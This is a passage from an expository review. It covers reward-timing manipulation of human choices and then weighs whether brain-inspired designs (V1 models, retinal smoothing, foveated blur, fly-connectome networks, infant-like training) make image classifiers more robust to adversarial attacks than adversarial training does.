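The task with two squares came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to compare mathematical models with psychological rules of thumb as ways of influencing choices. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry that did nearly as well as the trained adversary without a neural network. Its hand-written rule drew 69.8% of choices to the target among 262 people. The rule rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that people could discover a pattern. Choosing the other option interrupted the pattern.

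This supports the finding that reward timing can steer people, but it makes the trained adversary look less remarkable. *Behind RaCaS*, the winners' account, reports that one of their fixed schedules, which could not respond to the person, reached about 64%. Comparing the adversary's 70% with an even split therefore exaggerates what the neural networks contributed.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes the opposite from the competition, that quantitative models shape behaviour best. The conclusions may differ because the competition had separate tracks for fixed and adaptive schedules, and the hand-written rule won by adapting to each person. Neither result is a replication of the experiments on key-pressing or investment. Other researchers have since used a similar design on AI advice. They modelled how people respond to the explanations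 that accompany the advice, then altered the explanations to push people towards decisions the researchers had chosen. People often didn't notice anything odd.

It is less obvious whether the players in the two-option task made a mistake. Under the hand-written rule they earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28, and the rest 24.6. At one cent per reward, the difference was about three cents. The players also had a reason to prefer the target, because it had rewarded them more often when they tried it, and the algorithm had hidden the evidence that would have corrected them.

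The limit of 25 rewards per option also differs from a perturbation budget for images because it fixes the total number of rewards but not how far their timing may depart from an ordinary schedule. The change therefore isn't necessarily small. Each reward looks normal on its own, and players probably don't notice the manipulation, but Dezfouli and colleagues did not report asking them.

### Do any of these cases involve interference?

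Brood parasites and reward schedules are the clearest evidence here that an outside search can find and exploit weaknesses in brains. Interference isn't needed to explain either case. The Q-learning algorithm stores one number for each option, so its two values cannot overlap, but an adversary trained against it still steered 73.4% of its choices to the target. Any learner is open to this kind of manipulation if it learns only from the rewards it collects and treats their timing as independent of its own behaviour.

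In the gull chicks' response, the effects of separate features add up. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation better, and that explanation doesn't require superposition.

Of these cases, the tilt illusion is the most relevant to interference, because it depends on neurons with overlapping preferences. But the effect comes from suppression and occurs between neighbouring values of a single property, orientation. The interference theory makes the more unusual prediction that one property can distort the reading of an unrelated one if their directions overlap.

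Researchers could look for such a distortion by recording from IT and finding, for example, a surface texture whose direction overlaps with the one that separates two faces. Adding the texture should then shift people's judgements towards one face, and a texture with the opposite overlap should shift them towards the other. Predicting an illusion from recordings would be much stronger evidence for interference than explaining a familiar one afterwards.

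## Do designs borrowed from brains make AI more robust?

Brains have weaknesses that an outside search can exploit, but standard image classifiers fail after much smaller changes to an image. Researchers have therefore copied features of biological vision into artificial networks, from the junctions between cells in the retina to the blurry sight of infants, and many report gains in robustness. To judge such a gain, we need to compare it with the gain from adversarial training, which borrows nothing from biology, and to know how hard the researchers tried to break their own network.

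### What adversarial training achieves and what it costs

Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that give the lowest error under the worst allowed perturbation:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the size of δ at most ε.

Here L is the error on an image x with the correct label y, and the average runs over the training images. The attacker maximises the error and the trainer minimises it, so researchers call this a minimax objective. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so training uses the perturbation that projected gradient descent (PGD) finds. The network may stay vulnerable to a worse perturbation that PGD misses.

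This search adds a lot of computation to training. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards to get the error and backwards to get the gradients. Each PGD step adds another run in both directions, so training with three PGD steps takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training.

The four robust models that Reznik and colleagues compared with people had all learned this way, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The table shows their accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

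| Network | Clean images | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Even a leading robust network therefore misclassifies more than a third of images after a change that people would hardly notice.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean images. Suppose a coarse feature identifies the class correctly 80% of the time, while a faint pattern does so 95% of the time but is weak enough for an attacker to reverse. A standard network uses the pattern and is 95% accurate on clean images, but its accuracy falls to almost zero under attack. A robust network has to rely on the coarse feature, so it is 80% accurate with or without an attack.

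*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy 186 robust models lose on clean images. On ImageNet, they were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same architecture, though this may understate the loss because many of the ordinary networks used an older training recipe. The ten most robust models averaged 78%, compared with 91% for the best ordinary classifier, but this gap exaggerates the loss because the best classifier also differs in design and training.

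### How a defence can look stronger than it is

Random noise inside a network can make its gradients misleading, which weakens an attack without making the network less vulnerable. Suppose the true gradient for each pixel value has size 1, and each run of the network adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. An attacker who uses a single run gets the right sign for only 54% of the values. The changes in the wrong direction cancel most of those in the right direction, leaving 8% of the effect of an attack with every sign right. Averaging the gradients from 100 runs cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 1, so 84% of the signs are right and the attack has 68% of its full effect.

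Zhang and colleagues showed how much such details matter when they re-examined the classifier that pools noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. They ran AutoAttack first, then started again with PGD. Each row below PGD in the table adds an improvement to the attack in the row above. The L∞ budget was 8/255 for every attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
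| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a version with simpler pooling | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues ran a simple check that would have revealed the problem. They retrained the classifier's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failures on the unmodified classifier were weak evidence of robustness.

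The classifier had seemed convincing partly because it resembled human vision. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features, as such attacks do with many robust models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such resemblance can guide intuition but is not a reliable sign of robustness.

Standard tests can miss these problems. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), AutoAttack was much weaker than a tailored attack against networks that randomly transform their input. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) gives a counterexample to a popular list of five warning signs. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports extreme gradient masking even from a fully differentiable front end. Sparse coding layers raised the same concern,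 because their protection largely disappeared when Teti and co-workers attacked with full knowledge of the layer.

### A simulated V1

The best-known component borrowed from brains is a model of the primary visual cortex (V1). In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues started from a correlation across 30 image classifiers. Networks that better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 tended to be more accurate under weak white-box attacks. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the adversarially trained networks.

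They then replaced the first block of several networks with a fixed model of V1. It applies 512 filters at each position in the image, with orientations, sizes and stripe widths drawn from measurements of real neurons. Half the units imitate simple cells, which respond to a stripe in a particular place, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. Each unit then adds random noise with a variance equal to its activity, roughly as in real neurons. At the average response of 0.324 spikes in a 25-millisecond window, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.57, which is larger than the response. A trained layer compresses the result and passes it to the rest of the network.

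Dapello and colleagues attacked the models with PGD, calculating gradients through the V1 model and averaging them over ten noise draws at every step. They used L∞ budgets from 1/1020 to 1/255, as well as L2 and L1 budgets. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Corruptions are ordinary damage such as blur, noise and bad weather.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean images | White-box attacks | Corruptions |
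|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With the V1 model | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| With the V1 model but no noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

Without noise, the V1 filters raised accuracy under attack by only four points. Random gradients that hinder the attack can't fully explain why adding noise helped. When Dapello and colleagues trained with noise and switched it off for both the attack and the test, the network kept more than half of the gain, so learning from noisy signals must have changed the later layers. The combination of noise and V1 filters also mattered, since noise alone helped less than half as much as the full model.

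But the budgets were very small. The smallest, 1/1020, is a quarter of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, and the largest is a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. These tests were easy for a network trained to resist 4/255, so the near tie in the table overstates how well the V1 model compares with it. As the budget grew, the accuracy of the networks with the V1 model eventually fell to zero.

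The results also weaken the idea that resembling V1 makes a model robust. The versions with and without noise predicted V1 neurons' responses about equally well, but their accuracy under attack differed by 30 points.

Later studies have mostly used the V1 model to study other kinds of image damage. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) added a model of earlier visual processing and focused on corruptions. Its version for small images left out the noise. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) put the V1 model in a network trained on blurred pictures. Adding the model barely changed the network's accuracy on filtered images or its sensitivity to overall shape.

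### Smoothing in the retina

Neighbouring cells in the retina share electric current through channels called gap junctions. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, used a model of this circuit to filter images before a classifier saw them. The voltage Vᵢ of each cell follows

c · dVᵢ/dt = −g₀(Vᵢ − E) + Σ g(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ,

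where Iᵢ is the current driven by light, c is the cell's capacitance, g₀ and E describe leakage, and the sum runs over the cell's neighbours. Each gap junction has conductance g, so current flows from cells with a higher voltage to those with a lower one.

This smooths the image. If the light rises by the same amount everywhere, the cells' voltages rise together and no extra current flows between them. If the light instead rises and falls in a fine checkerboard, so that each cell's four neighbours change in the opposite direction, the steady change in voltage is smaller by a factor of 1 + 8g/g₀, which is nine if g equals g₀. The smoothing would mostly remove a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel but let a coarse one through.

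The reported gains are large. With the filter, ResNet-50 kept 47.5% accuracy under PGD attacks, compared with about 10% for two other filtering methods. After training on images with randomly blackened and whitened pixels, the network kept 83.1%, close to the baseline of about 89%.

There is reason to doubt these scores. After the noise training, ResNet-50 was more accurate under PGD (83.1%) than under the one-step fast gradient sign method (75.7%), and Inception V3 showed the same pattern. PGD is the stronger attack, so it should reduce accuracy at least as much when perturbations are limited to the same size. When it doesn't, the gradients it uses are probably misleading.

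The protection also disappeared when Yue and colleagues let gradients pass through a differentiable version of the filter during training. They suggest this may be why the cortex sends no feedback to the retina, since a fixed first stage keeps the signals stable. But the result is also consistent with gradient masking. A more convincing test would compute the whole attack through the filter and let it concentrate on coarse patterns, which smoothing barely changes.

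### Sharp in the centre, blurred at the edges

People see fine detail in less than 1% of their visual field, the part that falls on the fovea. Outside it, vision becomes blurrier and less colourful. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) introduces R-Blur, a method that imitates this. R-Blur adds noise to an image, picks a point to look at, then blurs the image and fades its colours more strongly farther from that point. At test time, the network averages its answers over five points chosen by a model of human gaze.

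Their experiment is especially useful because it tested several designs borrowed from biology under the same attack, Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. They used L∞ budgets from 0.002 to 0.008 (about 2/255) and comparable L2 budgets. Foveated resampling, another design inspired by the eye, keeps more pixels near the point of gaze and fewer elsewhere.

| Network | Clean images | Under attack | Corruptions |
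|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| Foveated resampling | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
| V1 model | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

Against these somewhat larger perturbations, the V1 model no longer came close to the robustness of adversarial training. R-Blur did better than the V1 model, but it protected much less than adversarial training and lost about as much clean accuracy. R-Blur was the best method against corruptions, where adversarial training hardly helped.

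Shah and Raj then removed one component at a time, using a smaller set of photographs. Noise during training contributed most to robustness, followed by the blur that increases with distance. Blurring the whole image evenly helped only slightly and reduced accuracy on clean images, so removing fine detail alone was not enough.

The researchers also used randomised smoothing to obtain a guarantee that doesn't depend on any attack. They ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculated how much the image could change without altering the most common answer. R-Blur achieved high certified accuracy for changes of L2 size 0.5 and 1.0, and more than half that accuracy when trained without noise. Gradient masking cannot produce this guarantee, so part of R-Blur's gain is real. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to a single run of the network.

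### Recurrence

Signals in the visual system also travel sideways and backwards, whereas many image classifiers pass them only forwards. In 2019, Kohitij Kar and colleagues compared pictures that both monkeys and standard networks recognised with pictures that only the monkeys recognised. For the second group, the object's identity could be read from activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT) about 30 milliseconds later. The delay suggests that recurrent processing, in which activity circulates through the same neurons, helps with difficult images.

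These were ordinary hard pictures, such as objects against confusing backgrounds, not adversarial ones. Dapello and colleagues tested a more relevant case, a recurrent network called CORnet-S whose layers imitate areas of the ventral stream. The strongest perturbations in that study, at an L∞ budget of 1/255, reduced the accuracy of both CORnet-S and ResNet-50 almost to chance. Adding the noisy V1 model helped both networks.

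There is no general reason for recurrence to stop an attack. A recurrent network run for five steps computes the same result as a feedforward network that applies the same weights five times, and an attacker can calculate gradients through all five steps. Recurrence would help only if each step moved the activity back towards the correct answer, and ordinary training for object recognition doesn't necessarily produce this behavior.

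### A network wired like a fly

The closest copy of a real circuit is a model of motion vision in the fruit fly. Its wiring comes from the connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. The model represents about 45,000 neurons of 64 types and has only 734 adjustable values, plus 7,427 in the decoder that reads out motion. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested how easily an attack could reverse the model's output for the direction of motion.

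Dhawan compared ten fly models with ordinary convolutional networks that had learned the same task. The attack used projected gradient descent (PGD) to change a video of drifting stripes until the model's reported direction was more than 90 degrees from the true one. A search then found the smallest L∞ budget, or maximum change to any pixel, at which the attack worked. The table gives the median of these budgets as a fraction of the stripes' contrast.

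| Network | Adjustable values | Contrast 0.5 | Contrast 0.25 | Contrast 0.1 | Contrast 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly model | 8,161 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Small network | 8,161 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Medium network | 50,002 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Large network | 988,418 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the two higher contrasts, where the data are best, the fly model tolerated a change about twice as large as the network of equal size did. The larger networks tolerated nearly as much as the fly model. At the two lower contrasts, only one or two networks of each size contributed, so the differences there are unreliable. At full contrast, the attack reversed none of the fly models at any budget up to 0.5, but it reversed three of the six other networks tested.

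All these perturbations are large by the standards of image classification. Stripes with contrast c vary by c/2 above and below the average brightness, so adding stripes of the same amplitude moving the other way would cancel their motion. For the fly model and the larger networks, the attack needed about half that amplitude. This advantage over simply adding opposing stripes is far smaller than the advantage attacks have in classifiers of photographs. Random noise of the same L∞ size as the attack never reversed the answer in 660 attempts.

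The comparison doesn't show that the fly's wiring makes the model robust. The fly model is also recurrent, shares its adjustable values among all neurons of the same type, uses a different decoder and was trained for 250,000 steps instead of 30,000. Dhawan therefore treats the results as a difference between families of models. To isolate the wiring's effect, researchers could scramble the connections while keeping the cell types, recurrence and training the same.

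### Training on neural recordings

Instead of building a brain's structure into a network, researchers can train the network to respond as the brain does. One way is to compare how similar two images look to each system. If B(i, j) measures the similarity of the neural responses to images i and j, and N(i, j) is the corresponding similarity in the network, training minimises

classification error + α Σ [N(i, j) − B(i, j)]²,

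where α sets how much the match to the brain matters.

In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues used a penalty of this kind based on recordings from mouse V1. According to Dapello and colleagues, it made networks that classified greyscale CIFAR images more robust to noise and white-box attacks, but the method makes it hard to tell which property of the mouse's brain helped. Kong and colleagues report that Safarani and colleagues improved a network's robustness to common corruptions by training it both to classify images and to predict responses in macaque V1.

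In 2022, Joel Dapello and other researchers moved to a later visual area, the IT cortex, and fitted networks to recordings from it in six macaques. The networks became more robust to adversarial attacks, and their errors became more like people's. These improvements carried over to images in a different style but not to kinds of object missing from the neural data. This suggests that matching IT didn't teach the networks a general way of seeing, which we would expect to help with new objects too.

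Networks trained on neural data are harder to fool, plausibly because they learn to ignore the fine detail that many attacks alter. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, using networks fitted to successive areas of the human ventral stream. Networks fitted to higher areas relied less on fine patterns and more on coarse patterns and the narrow band of medium detail that people use to recognise objects.

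Shao and colleagues then trained other networks to have the same preferences without any neural data. In some cases they filtered the images, and in others they added noise that masked particular levels of detail. None of these networks became more robust to adversarial attacks. The preference for coarser patterns accompanies the robustness gained from neural data but is therefore not enough to cause it.

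This agrees with Shah and Raj's finding that even blurring helped little. It also gives another reason to doubt the gap-junction filter's very high scores, since smoothing mainly suppresses fine patterns. But Shao and colleagues only ruled out one explanation and did not find the correct one.

### Learning to see like an infant

Newborns have blurry vision, weak sensitivity to contrast and little sense of colour, all of which improve over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) turned measurements of these changes into a training schedule from birth to age 25. They started training the network on blurred, nearly grey images with the weakest patterns removed at every level of detail, then gradually made the images normal. In the main version, each pass through the training set represented two months of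 life.

This made the network rely much more on shape to recognise objects. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape in 34% of the cases where it named either. The network with the infant-like schedule did so 83% of the time, though its ordinary accuracy was 4.3 points lower. Adults choose the shape about 96% of the time. The limited sensitivity to contrast mattered most, while blur alone had little effect. Presenting the same stages in random order produced a weaker preference for shape.

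The network was also much more accurate on images damaged in ordinary ways. It was about twice as accurate as the standard network at high levels of noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with defects such as heavy compression.

Under PGD, the network trained on the infant-like schedule had an accuracy of 39%, compared with 11% for the standard network. The L∞ budget was only 0.001, about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image and a sixteenth of 4/255. Some of the other tests that Lu and colleagues call adversarial attacks add random noise instead of searching for a weakness. Adversarially trained networks did well against the white-box attacks. The infant-like schedule is not yet a good alternative where attacks are expected, but it was better than adversarial training for many kinds of ordinary damage, such as bad weather, and needed 4.62 times less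 computing.

The ecological vision hypothesis, which Frank Tong and Hojin Jang proposed in 2026, also attributes the robustness of human vision to the conditions in which people learn to see. In earlier work, they pointed out that much of what reaches the retina is blurred, because objects are out of focus or seen outside the fovea, while networks usually train on sharp photographs. They found that training networks on a mixture of clear and blurry images made them more sensitive to shape, more tolerant of noise and better at predicting neural responses.

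Everyday experience could explain why people tolerate fog, distance and poor focus, but it is less obvious why it would protect them against calculated perturbations, which hardly ever occur in nature. Learning from degraded images may make a network rely on features that are also harder for an attacker to change, and the small gains against very small perturbations are consistent with this. Shao and colleagues' results show that using coarser features doesn't automatically bring this benefit.

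### Which gains survive, and does less interference explain them?

Among these methods, only adversarial training has kept a large gain under strong attacks at the standard ImageNet budget, and even its most robust models still categorise many images differently from people. Of the borrowed designs, the noisy V1 model and R-Blur have the best evidence of a real gain. The V1 model kept much of its benefit with the noise switched off, and R-Blur has certified results. Much of the gain in both came from training with noise. Foveated blur and the infant-like schedule are more useful against ordinary damage, where the V1 model also helps a little. The fly model's advantage is real for small networks but may have little to do with its wiring.

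Noise could make a network more robust without reducing interference. Suppose a linear readout is 1 unit above its threshold and its weight vector has a length of 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each neuron gives the readout's total a standard deviation of 2.5, so the readout is wrong 34% of the time. Training with this noise favours shorter weights. If the length falls to 1 and the readout is still 1 unit above its threshold, it is wrong only 2% of the time, and the smallest change in activity that reaches the threshold grows from 0.2 to 1. This improvement does not require the features to overlap less than before, or to have overlapped at all.

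None of the experiments with designs borrowed from brains measured how much features overlap while holding everything else constant. Adversarial training doesn't settle the question either, because it reduces superposition in some networks and adds features in others.

The V1 model offers a practical way to test the theory. At each position in the image, its trained layer compresses the outputs of 512 filters into the 64 channels that ResNet-50 normally has at that stage. Researchers could gradually widen this layer while keeping the filters and the training noise the same. They would also need comparison networks with the same number of extra weights elsewhere, because larger networks can be more robust for other reasons. If interference at this stage matters, the networks with the wider layer should have smaller overlaps and resist larger perturbations than comparison networks with the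 same clean accuracy.
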